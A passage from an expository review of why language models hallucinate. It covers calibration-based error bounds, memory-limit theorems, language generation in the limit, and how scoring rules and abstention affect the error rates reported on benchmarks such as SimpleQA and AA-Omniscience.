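If the training text never gives a person's birthday, the classifier can do no better than chance on that person. Suppose it accepts *k* of the 365 dates. It rejects the true birthday with probability 1 − *k*/365 and accepts a wrong date with probability *k*/365. True and wrong dates are equally common in the test, so the error rate is one half for every *k*. Doubling this gives 1, so these people contribute their full share of the missing mass to the bound.

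Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This figure leaves out some small corrections. The full bound, which holds with probability at least 99%, is

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *N* is the number of training examples and the *singleton rate* is the number of people whose birthday appears once, divided by *N*. With a billion examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the minimum is 18.9%, less any miscalibration. With a million examples, it is only 7.7%. The original Kalai–Vempala bound gives no information about birthdays at the same 99% confidence, because there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one and the correction 300*F*/*H* is then 0.82.

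The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. Suppose 10,000 training examples mention 2,000 people once each and another 400 people 20 times each. The singleton rate is then 20%, although 83% of the people appear only once. The error rate also gives more weight to frequently mentioned people, so a user who asks mainly about obscure people should expect more errors.

The proof concerns errors about birthdays that the training text omits. A model may perfectly remember the birthdays that appear once, but they matter because their number indicates how many others are missing from the text.

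The theorem's lower bound on errors is close to zero for country capitals because texts mention every one of them many times, leaving almost no missing mass. The bound is also close to zero for grammar and spelling, because err_iiv is near zero. Most grammatical sentences are missing from any training text, but they follow patterns, so a good classifier can recognize a valid sentence it has never seen.

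A model can still make errors when the minimum error rate is zero. Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though most real publications appear in several places. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be one cause.

### How finite data creates the conflict

A perfect copy of the real distribution would be perfectly realistic and make no errors, because the theorems assume that real text contains none. Realism and factuality are therefore compatible in principle, unlike realism and accuracy in restoring a blurred photograph. The conflict arises because the model learns from a limited sample, and training can make it calibrated without teaching it the facts that the sample omits.

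More data can therefore help, but perhaps slowly. Kalai and Vempala note that in many data sets a constant fraction of the entities appear only once, however large the data set. The bound depends on the share of all mentions that these entities make up, which can still fall. If the frequency of the *k*th most common fact is proportional to 1/*k*², for example, a hundred times as much data reduces that share only about tenfold.

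A model can also avoid errors by always answering "I don't know" or by repeating training passages, but either way it fits the distribution of text badly. If real text answers 90% of questions and abstains on the rest, the model that always abstains has a δ of 0.9, and its making no errors is consistent with the theorem.

A more useful model would give the answers it had learned and abstain on the rest. Suppose every question in real text is answered, and the training text covers 80% of the questions that people ask, weighted by frequency. This model makes no errors, and its δ is 0.2, the lowest value the theorem allows apart from the small corrections. Its text differs from real text only where it says it doesn't know and a human writer would have known the answer. Most users would accept that, although many tests give no credit for abstaining.

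Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem, and the theorem already covers that case. People write "I don't know" about what they themselves don't know, which differs from what is missing from the model's training text.

### Giving up calibration

A truthful model has to be miscalibrated in this sense, but whether miscalibration makes a model more truthful depends on how the model departs from calibration. The table compares three ways of answering questions about a large group of people whose birthdays are missing from the training text. It assumes that the birthdays are spread evenly over the year and that real text always gives the date.

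| Response | δ | Lowest error rate the theorem allows | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random date | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always "15 June" | 0.997 | 0% | 99.7% |
| Always "I don't know" | 1 | 0% | 0% |

Always answering "15 June" gives up calibration and gains nothing. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove a general version of this point without relying on calibration. Suppose there are at most *K* facts and |*U*| statements outside the training data, all equally likely to be true. Each unseen statement is then true with probability at most *K*/|*U*|. If a model *innovates*, meaning that it gives some probability to at least one unseen statement, that statement is false with probability at least 1 − *K*/|*U*|, so the model hallucinates with at least that probability.

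By itself, this is a weak conclusion, because a model that hallucinates once in a trillion outputs would satisfy it. Das and Srivastava therefore also prove a bound on the rate. With probability at least 1 − *c*, for any *c* between *K*/|*U*| and 1,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − *K*/(*c*|*U*|)).

If there are a million facts and a billion unseen statements, for example, then with 99% confidence, at least 90% of the unseen statements the model makes are false. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the training text, so more data helps only if it leads the model to make fewer unseen statements.

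Their experiment is less convincing than the proof. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the rate of new outputs closely matched the rate of hallucination. But the judges, one human and four language models, decided only whether each output could be a review, which tests whether the text is plausible rather than true.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the Kalai–Vempala relationship on data in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. They first trained models on 10,000 film records, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. These models predicted each item from the one before it. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, hallucination rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is why hallucination could stay below the monofact rate. They treated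 the bound as a guide and didn't strictly check it.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned small language models on invented biographies and deliberately miscalibrated some of them by repeating 5% of the examples ten times. In Google's T5-Small, repetition late in training reduced hallucination by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on specific facts stayed about the same, while ordinary training would have kept improving it. In two versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. Added miscalibration can therefore reduce or increase hallucination, as the table would suggest. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model trained this way might bring up the repeated facts too often.

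### Unseen facts that a model can infer

The most important objection to these results is that people correctly infer many facts they have never read. The theorems don't cover facts that follow from rules, such as 17 < 252,395. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) makes the same distinction between arbitrary facts and *systematic* ones, which a model can get right without having seen them. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about systematic facts.

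Many facts can be partly predicted from others. If someone eats the same lunch every day, a model can predict next Tuesday's. Kalai and Vempala allow for this by assuming that no unseen statement is more than *r* times as likely to be true as the average unseen statement. The correction for sparsity is then *r* times as large, which can easily make the bound useless. For example, suppose a model has to name people's native languages from a list of 100, and can infer the right one from their birthplaces 95% of the time. Some unseen statements are then 95 times as likely to be true as the average, and the correction is greater than 1.

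The validity test still gives a useful result. A calibrated model would give the inferred language a probability of 95% and divide the rest among the other 99. The theorem then requires an error rate of at least 4%, compared with over 99% for unseen birthdays. If the model always named the inferred language, it would be wrong 5% of the time. Its actual error rate would be nearly 10%, because it also sometimes names another language when the inferred one is right. Posterior sampling causes the same near-doubling of error in image restoration.

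*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) responds to this objection by arguing that any inference of this kind assumes past regularities will continue. Since they sometimes don't, a system that generalizes will sometimes be wrong. This is true, but it doesn't imply any particular error rate, and a model that infers well could make very few errors.

How much the theorems matter in practice therefore depends on how many of the facts people ask about are arbitrary. Birthdays, death dates and the details of town meetings mostly are. Das and Srivastava's result has the same limitation, because it also assumes the model has no information about which unseen statements are more likely to be true.

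### Calibration before and after post-training

The theorems apply to a model after pretraining only if it is calibrated, and some evidence suggests that models are calibrated at that stage. Kalai and colleagues reprint plots from OpenAI's GPT-4 report that compare the model's probabilities for multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were right. The two agreed closely after pretraining and less closely after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good outputs.

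The plots show calibration in the more familiar sense, which is whether the model's confidence in an answer matches its accuracy. In the theorems, calibration means that the model's statements match the frequencies in real text. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge the difference. A model that abstains whenever it doesn't know the answer can have perfectly accurate confidence and still be miscalibrated in the theorems' sense.

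Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measured confidence on open questions, where the same answer can be worded in many ways. They drew 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. A calibrated model should be right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. They ran more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, with models of many sizes. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including some with fewer than a billion parameters.

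Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and one fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than a version that had also undergone *direct preference optimization*, which trains a model to favor the responses that raters preferred. The first two learned by predicting text, which rewards accurate probabilities. A model rewarded for correct answers gets the most reward by always giving its best guess. Base models, by contrast, became underconfident on mathematics problems when they were allowed to write out their reasoning.

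*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise concludes that post-training harms calibration even when it improves accuracy. Kalai and Vempala interpret the GPT-4 plots as a sign that post-training trades calibration for less hallucination. The plots are consistent with this, but they don't show that the loss of calibration caused the improvement. Overconfidence is more like the second row of the table, where the model always answers "15 June", than the third, where it abstains.

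Post-training doesn't have to leave a model overconfident. In one test in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025), the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.195 after direct preference optimization, and further fine-tuning for calibration reduced it to 0.024. A model with accurate confidence can still abstain when its confidence is low, so it doesn't have to hallucinate at the rate the theorems give for base models.

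## Limited memory and full coverage: two other sources of proved error

A model can get a fact wrong even if the fact was in its training data, because its memory is limited. It can also avoid errors by producing only a few safe outputs, but then it leaves out most valid outputs. Researchers have proved limits of both kinds, and neither limit depends on the model being calibrated.

### Memory as a membership test

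Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, treat recall as a test of whether a claim belongs to a stored set. They imagine a very large universe of plausible claims, such as every pairing of a person with a possible phone number, of which a small random subset are facts. The training data contains all the facts, so the missing mass is zero, and the model may treat every other claim as false. The model gives each claim it is tested on a confidence score between 0 and 1. Because the facts are arbitrary, the model has to store information about which claims are facts.

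Their theorem gives the least memory that can achieve a required accuracy. Let *μ*_K be the distribution of the model's scores for facts and *μ*_N the distribution of its scores for non-facts. If facts are a tiny share of the universe, then

bits needed per fact = min KL(*μ*_K ‖ *μ*_N),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with logarithms to base 2. The minimum is over all pairs of distributions that meet the accuracy requirement.

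Suppose the model must accept every fact but may also accept 1% of the non-facts. The formula gives log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits per fact. A counting argument gives the same number. Each memory state determines which claims the model accepts, and these make up about 1% of the universe. A random set of *n* facts falls entirely within that 1% with probability about (1/100)ⁿ. The memory therefore needs at least about 100ⁿ states to handle every possible set of *n* facts, which takes *n* × log₂(100) bits.

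If the model may also forget 10% of the facts, the cost falls to

0.9 log₂(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.99) ≈ 5.5 bits per fact.

Accepting no falsehoods takes far more memory. Suppose the universe is every string of 15 letters, and 15,145 of these strings are facts. Storing the facts exactly takes about 58 bits each. A model that accepted only half of the facts and no non-facts would still need about 29 bits per fact. Both figures grow without limit as the universe grows, while accepting 1% of non-facts still takes about 6.6 bits per fact.

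A low rate of false acceptance can still cause many wrong answers. Suppose a model tests all 365 possible birthdays for one person and accepts 1% of the wrong ones. It will accept the right date and, on average, 3.6 wrong dates. If it then names one of the accepted dates at random, it will be wrong about 73% of the time.

### Why scarce memory can produce confident errors

Guo and Li also work out the best use of limited memory under *log-loss*, a common training penalty. For a score *x*, the penalty is −ln *x* if the claim is a fact and −ln(1 − *x*) if it isn't. They prove that the best model gives the same score to every fact and to a share *q* of the non-facts, and gives all the other non-facts a score of 0. This takes log₂(1/*q*) bits per fact, so a model with three bits per fact gives one non-fact in eight the same score as the facts.

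Forgetting is a poor alternative under log-loss because giving a fact a score of 0 carries an infinite penalty. Giving non-facts middling scores doesn't help either. If no fact has a score of 0.4, the model can lower every non-fact at 0.4 to 0. This reduces the penalty and needs no extra memory, because the divergence depends only on how often non-facts get the scores that facts get. The remaining errors have the same score as the facts, so no confidence threshold can remove them without also removing the facts.

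That shared score depends on the mix of claims in training. With three bits per fact and equal numbers of facts and non-facts, the best score is 8/9, or 89%. With a thousand non-facts for every fact, it is below 1%. The theorem therefore proves that a model with too little memory can't distinguish some falsehoods from facts. The model's confidence in those falsehoods depends on how much weight training gives to recognizing facts.

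This is a limit on factuality, and it involves none of the three meanings of plausibility. Guo and Li assume that all the claims in the universe are plausible, but their proof includes no reward for natural or fluent text, so a model that wrote clumsily would face the same limit.

### Tests with random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li trained small neural networks to recognize 15,145 random 15-letter strings. The networks had between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. As the theorem predicts, some non-facts scored as high as the facts. The networks' scores reflected about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the accuracy they reached. In one run with a smaller universe, that minimum was 1.6 bits per fact. At that level, the theorem predicts that a third of all non-facts will receive as much confidence as facts. When Guo and Li increased the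 penalty for failing to recognize a fact, the networks recognized facts more confidently but also accepted many more falsehoods.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, by training a small set of added parameters, called an *adapter*, and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The model had to recognize either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The false ISBNs had real prefixes and valid check digits. In all twelve runs, the information in the scores was between 14% and 22% above the minimum. Pretraining helped the model learn faster but didn't noticeably improve the balance between memory and errors.

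The experiments support the predicted pattern of errors, but Guo and Li deliberately made memory scarce, so the results don't show that large models run out of it. They argue that even a large model has little room for random facts, because grammar and other regularities compete for the same capacity and training favors whatever improves prediction more. In one experiment they cite, a model with about 253 million parameters correctly answered only about 40% of questions about invented people who had appeared four times in its training text. Further training on such facts can devote more memory to them, and retrieval avoids the limit by supplying memory outside the model.

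### When each question has one answer

People usually ask a model for an answer rather than for a verdict on a claim. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, prove a memory limit for this task. There are *N* questions, each with one correct answer chosen at random from *K* options. The model sees the answers to *M* of the questions, stores at most *B* bits about them and must answer every question. Its overall error rate is then at least

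(*M*/*N*) δ\*(*B*/*M*) + (1 − *M*/*N*)(1 − 1/*K*).

The second part is the error from guessing on questions the model never saw. The first part comes from limited memory. The function δ\*(*r*) is the lowest possible error rate when the model has *r* bits for each answer it saw. It is the smallest *D* for which

log₂ *K* − *h*(*D*) − *D* log₂(*K* − 1) ≤ *r*,

where *h*(*D*) = −*D* log₂ *D* − (1 − *D*) log₂(1 − *D*). The first term, log₂ *K*, is the cost of storing one answer exactly, and the other two are the savings from allowing a share *D* of the answers to be wrong.

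With ten options, storing an exact answer takes log₂(10), or about 3.32 bits, so 160 bits can hold about 48 answers. If the model must use those 160 bits to store 500 answers, at least 65% of them will be wrong, even though it saw them all in training. This bound is lenient because it leaves out the memory needed to store which questions the model saw.

In the birthday example, the membership test used 6.6 bits per birthday and led to a wrong answer 73% of the time. With the same memory and 365 options, δ\* is only about 15%. A memory designed for answering questions makes far fewer errors here than one designed for judging separate claims, so the design that produces the confident errors Guo and Li derive is not the best use of scarce memory for every purpose.

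More training facts need not make the best possible model worse, because it can ignore some of them, but ignoring most of them isn't always the best policy. Suppose a model is trained on the answers to 5,000 ten-way questions and has 160 bits of memory. If it stores 48 answers exactly and guesses the rest, its error rate is 89.1%. If it spreads the bits over all 5,000, the lowest possible error rate is 83.1%. Storing 48 answers exactly is more useful if the model may abstain, since it can then give 48 correct answers and no wrong ones.

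Wang and colleagues tested these ideas by teaching language models invented facts, each pairing a random name with a digit from 0 to 9. They varied the adapter's size through a setting called *rank*. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, gave the wrong digit for a name it had seen in training. Random guessing would be wrong 90% of the time.

| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
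|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5.2% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 2,048 | 11.8% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 8,192 | 70.4% | 38.2% | 10.5% |
| 28,672 | 88.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

The errors rose with the number of facts and fell with the size of the adapter, as the theory predicts. But limited capacity is probably not the main cause. The digits for 8,192 names contain about 27,000 bits. In one of Guo and Li's ISBN runs, an adapter with about 209,000 parameters stored roughly 34,000 bits. The rank-4 adapter for Qwen3-8B has about three million parameters, yet it got 70% of the 8,192 digits wrong. Guo and Li trained for 80 passes through the data, while Wang and colleagues trained for only ten, so the larger adapter may have needed more training. Wang and colleagues also warn against treating an adapter's rank as the number of bits in their theorem.

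Some errors also seem to come from trouble retrieving a stored fact. Another model that had learned 2,048 facts got 5.2% of them wrong when asked directly, but 19.6% wrong when the researchers paraphrased the question.

A model has less to memorize when the answers follow regular patterns. In one test, Wang and colleagues asked 8,192 questions whose answers all followed from 820 underlying facts. The error rate was 9.1%, compared with 44.7% when every answer was independent.

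### Generating valid text without knowing all the rules

In the next group of theorems, memory is unlimited and the model eventually sees every valid output. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, define a *language* as a set of valid strings of text. An opponent secretly chooses one language from a list of candidates, which may be infinite, and reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, an algorithm must produce a string it hasn't seen. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs are valid. Every language in the list must be infinite, or the algorithm could run out of new strings.

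For example, suppose the strings are positive whole numbers. Each candidate language contains every power of ten and all the numbers up to some limit, which differs between candidates. One further candidate contains every number. An algorithm can succeed by producing only powers of ten, which are valid in every candidate language.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that some algorithm succeeds for every list of candidates, even if nobody could identify the correct one. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) outlines the method. At each step, the algorithm selects a chain of candidates that fit all the strings seen so far, with each candidate contained in the one before it. It then produces a string from a candidate far along the chain. Eventually the true language becomes a permanent member of the chain, and the algorithm draws only from it or candidates contained in it, so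 its outputs are valid.

But this caution can limit the algorithm to a small part of the language, such as the powers of ten. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether an algorithm could guarantee validity without giving up breadth.

### Why full breadth conflicts with validity

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that for most collections of languages, a large class of models can't have both validity and breadth. They define both in terms of the model's *range*, meaning every string it has any chance of producing. Validity requires the range to contain only valid strings. Their definition of breadth is strict, and requires the range to include every valid string the model hasn't yet seen.

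The number example is simple enough for a full proof. Suppose an algorithm achieves both goals for every candidate with a limit. The opponent first reveals numbers as if the limit were 5. At some point the algorithm's range must match that language, so it leaves out 6. The opponent then reveals 6 and continues as if the limit were 6, until the range leaves out 7. By raising the limit this way forever, the opponent eventually reveals every number, so the true language is the one with no limit. But the algorithm has left out valid numbers infinitely many times, so it fails for that language no matter how much computing power it has.

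Any finite set of examples from the unlimited language also fits a language with a limit. An algorithm can identify the true language from valid examples alone only if every candidate has a finite set of telltale strings that no smaller candidate fully contains. Dana Angluin proved a version of this condition in 1980, and many interesting collections of languages fail it.

Kalavasis and colleagues show that achieving breadth and validity together is as hard as identifying the language. If a model could produce exactly the unseen valid strings, another algorithm could compare the model's range with the candidate languages and find the correct one. Their proof requires a way to check whether the model could ever produce a given string. They show that such a check exists for any model that writes one token at a time, including current language models. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation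 in the Limit* (2024) and *On Characterizations for Language Generation* later extended the impossibility result to all generators.

The theorem also holds when the examples are random draws instead of an opponent's choices. But under the theorem, a model fails if its range contains one invalid string or omits one valid string, even if that string has a probability of one in a trillion. The theorem therefore gives no minimum rate of hallucination, unlike the bounds for calibrated models.

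Breadth is also different from realism. A model that wrote the same sentence 99.9% of the time could have full breadth if it gave every other valid string some tiny probability, but any judge would soon recognize its output. A program that repeats random passages from an error-free training sample never has full breadth, because it can't write anything new. Yet as that random sample grows, the distribution of the program's output gets as close as one likes to the distribution of real text. The theorem therefore allows a model to be always valid and almost perfectly realistic.

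### What negative examples add

The conflict disappears if the model also receives invalid strings labeled as invalid. It can then use a method that goes back to Mark Gold's work in 1967, which is to choose, at each step, the first candidate on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Every wrong candidate differs from the true language in at least one string, and the model rejects the candidate once that string appears with its label. Only finitely many wrong candidates come before the true language on the list, so the model eventually settles on the true language and can generate all of it.

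Valid examples alone can't do this. If the true limit is 5, no valid example contradicts the guess that there is no limit. Seeing 6 labeled invalid rules out that guess. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes that, in general, programs that detect hallucinations need examples of errors.

Kalavasis and colleagues see this as theoretical support for post-training with human feedback, which can mark outputs as wrong. The support is limited because their theorem assumes every string eventually appears with a correct label, while human raters see only a small sample of outputs and sometimes approve false ones.

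### Partial breadth and rare errors

A model can have a lot of breadth without full coverage. Later papers, including *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026), measure breadth as *density*, the share of the language that the algorithm produces. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing algorithm that eventually makes no errors and guarantees a density of one half. No algorithm can guarantee more in this game, because the opponent can reveal half of the strings before the algorithm produces them.

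That algorithm may take a very long time to produce any particular string. Ganju and colleagues therefore rank the strings by preference, give each one a deadline, and count a string toward density only if the algorithm produces it in time. They prove that for some collections, any algorithm that eventually stops making errors can have a density of zero, however late the deadlines are.

To see why in the number example, suppose smaller numbers rank higher and the opponent spends a very long time revealing numbers as if the limit were 5. During that time, an algorithm that has stopped making errors can output only powers of ten and numbers below 5. If the opponent later reveals that the limit is higher, the deadlines for many of the newly valid numbers will already have passed.

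The algorithm can solve this problem by occasionally guessing numbers above the apparent limit. These guesses are errors if the limit is real, but otherwise they let the algorithm meet its deadlines. Suppose the deadline for the number *i* is step *i*². By step 1,000,000, only the first 1,000 numbers are due, so the algorithm can cover them with guesses on roughly 0.1% of its steps. By step 100,000,000, that share falls to 0.01%. Ganju and colleagues prove that an algorithm can reach a density of one half with a hallucination rate that shrinks toward zero if the deadlines grow faster than linearly with rank. If the deadline for the number *i* were step 10*i*, the algorithm would have to keep guessing on a substantial share of its steps, so its error rate would not shrink toward zero.

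In this setting, rare hallucination makes breadth possible, but more hallucination doesn't always help. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) constructs a collection for which an algorithm that never errs achieves as much breadth as any algorithm that errs.

Ganju and colleagues describe the higher-ranked strings as "more plausible" or simpler. Plausibility here means an order of preference that someone chooses in advance, such as shorter computer programs before longer ones, rather than realism or how convincing a reader finds the output. The other theorems about breadth concern validity, not plausibility. Validity corresponds to factuality if the valid strings are true statements.

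### An impossibility theorem about excess confidence

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, proves a different result about how the parts of a model combine their knowledge. He treats the parts as bidders in an auction, competing to influence the answer. When they all compete over the same relevant fact, no way of combining their bids can do four things at once: report the parts' knowledge truthfully, add no confidence beyond what they supplied, keep every relevant part involved, and give the best answer their knowledge allows.

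Karpowicz defines hallucination as confidence that exceeds what the parts justify. An answer can be a hallucination in this sense and still be true, so the theorem sets no minimum rate of false statements. It also doesn't concern realism or a reader's approval. In his version for transformers, the design behind most current language models, the measured excess confidence depends on how an analyst divides the model into parts, so it can change while the output stays the same.

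## Guessing, abstaining and how answers are graded

A calibrated model must make some false statements about facts missing from its training text, but a model that declines to answer can avoid them. In question answering, where faithfulness means factuality, abstaining can therefore avoid the proved conflicts between plausibility and faithfulness. How many correct answers the model loses by abstaining depends on how well it can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Grading can discourage abstention, because most tests give no credit for "I don't know" and developers use test scores to choose between models and training methods.

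### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*L* for an error. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is greater than 0, the score for abstaining, only if

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the best choice changes with the penalty.

| Penalty *L* | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score for answering | Best choice |
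|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |

An equivalent rule gives partial credit for abstaining and none for an error. If "I don't know" earns 75% credit, answering again raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be correct.

Grading by accuracy alone doesn't penalize wrong answers, so any guess that might be right beats abstaining. A random guess at someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the better strategy whatever the test-taker believes, as long as the list of possible answers is finite and one of them is right, because at least one answer must then have some chance of being right. Of the ten influential language model tests they examined, only WildBench gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even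 on WildBench, a fair answer with factual errors can get 5 or 6 points out of 10, while an "I don't know" that doesn't help the user may get 3 or 4.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that a wrong weight limit for an elevator does more harm than an invented meaning for an acronym.

The rule also assumes that the model's confidence is accurate. If a model is 90% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time, then with a penalty of 3, its confidence implies an average of 0.6 points per answer, but its actual average will be −0.6.

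### A consistency check on four models

Kalai and colleagues tried a simple abstention method on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They used Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. The researchers kept the first answer if they were and recorded an abstention if they weren't.

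The table shows the results when the prompt didn't mention scoring. The error rates are calculated from the published average scores, so they may be off by a point because of rounding.

| Model | Right, alone | Right, with check | Wrong, alone | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

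The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude. It also lowered accuracy by between 3 and 13 percentage points, because roughly 20% to 35% of the answers it withheld were right. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the check, though it is worthwhile for all four models if the penalty for an error is more than about half a point.

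The consistency check missed many errors because a model can give the same wrong answer twice. A model that always answered "15 June" when asked for an unknown birthday would pass every time.

The researchers then repeated the test, stating the scoring rule in every prompt, with error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. Stating a penalty of 1 improved all four models' scores under that penalty, even without the consistency check. GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22, while Gemini 3 Pro gained only 0.03. When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, because it had previously abstained on about a third of the questions.

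When the rule was stated, the consistency check improved every model's score at every penalty. Kalai and colleagues conclude that stating the rule would encourage developers to adopt such methods. At a penalty of 0, however, they used a different version of the check, in which the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained, so the gains of one or two points at that setting don't measure the effect of abstaining.

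At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them. Under the stated rule, a penalty of 3 made answering worthwhile only when an answer was more than 75% likely to be right, but the negative scores mean that fewer than 75% of each model's answers were right. In all but one case, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but they still answered too often.

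The experiment shows which methods a scoring rule would favor, but it doesn't test whether new scoring rules would change how developers train their models. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely say how confident they want a model to be before it answers.

### Similar accuracy, very different error rates

In OpenAI's announcement of their earlier paper, Kalai and colleagues compared two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini was slightly more accurate, answering 24% of questions correctly, compared with 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, a small reasoning model from the GPT-5 family. But o4-mini answered 75% incorrectly and abstained on only 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% incorrectly and abstained on 52%.

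For the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues similarly compared o4-mini with GPT-5-mini, and also told both models to make their best guess.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no scoring rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no scoring rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

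These figures also show that GPT-5-mini was better than chance at choosing when to abstain. When told to guess, it answered about 62 percentage points more of the questions, 5.8 points correctly and 55.9 incorrectly. So only about one in eleven of the answers it had been withholding was right. If it had abstained equally often but at random, it would have been right on about 8% of all questions instead of 16%.

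Even without the instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini gave more wrong answers than right ones, so it too would have scored below zero with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

### Error rates in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test, run by the company Artificial Analysis, that penalizes wrong answers. Models answer from memory, without web search. The original version had 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1.

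When Artificial Analysis introduced the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The best models now do much better. In Artificial Analysis' current results, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest score, 67. It therefore answers about 12% of the questions incorrectly.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest "hallucination rates", at 4%. Artificial Analysis calculates this rate by dividing the wrong answers by all responses that aren't fully right, including abstentions and partial answers. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) describes Carbon as hallucinating on 4.2% of factual questions, but it also reports that Carbon answers at least 45% of the questions correctly, so Carbon is wrong on at most 2.3% of all questions.

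The published figures also imply that Carbon answers at most about 66% of the questions correctly, because its score is no higher than 64, the third-best result, and its error rate is so low. The table puts these results on a common scale, using the 54% accuracy and 88% hallucination rate that *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports for Gemini 3 Pro.

| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
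|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 54% | 40% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 45–66% | 1–2% | 33–53% |

Version 1.1, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it, so easier questions don't explain the difference between Google's two models. Gemini 3 Pro nearly always answered, and was wrong on two questions in five. Gemini 4 Carbon almost never gives a wrong answer, but it gives no fully correct answer to at least a third of the questions.

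Which of the two leading models is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With a penalty of 1, Fable 5.2 scores higher than Carbon. With a penalty of 9, the same answers would score about −30 for Fable 5.2 and at least 24 for Carbon. Fable 5.2 might abstain more if the prompt stated the higher penalty, so this comparison reflects its usual behavior rather than the best it could do.

A model that knows more doesn't always make fewer errors. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the original questions and had a hallucination rate of 72.6%, compared with 63.6% for Fable 5. Its shares of right and wrong answers both rose by 1.8 percentage points, so its score didn't change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports the same pattern for Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. On the test's public questions, Mythos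 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

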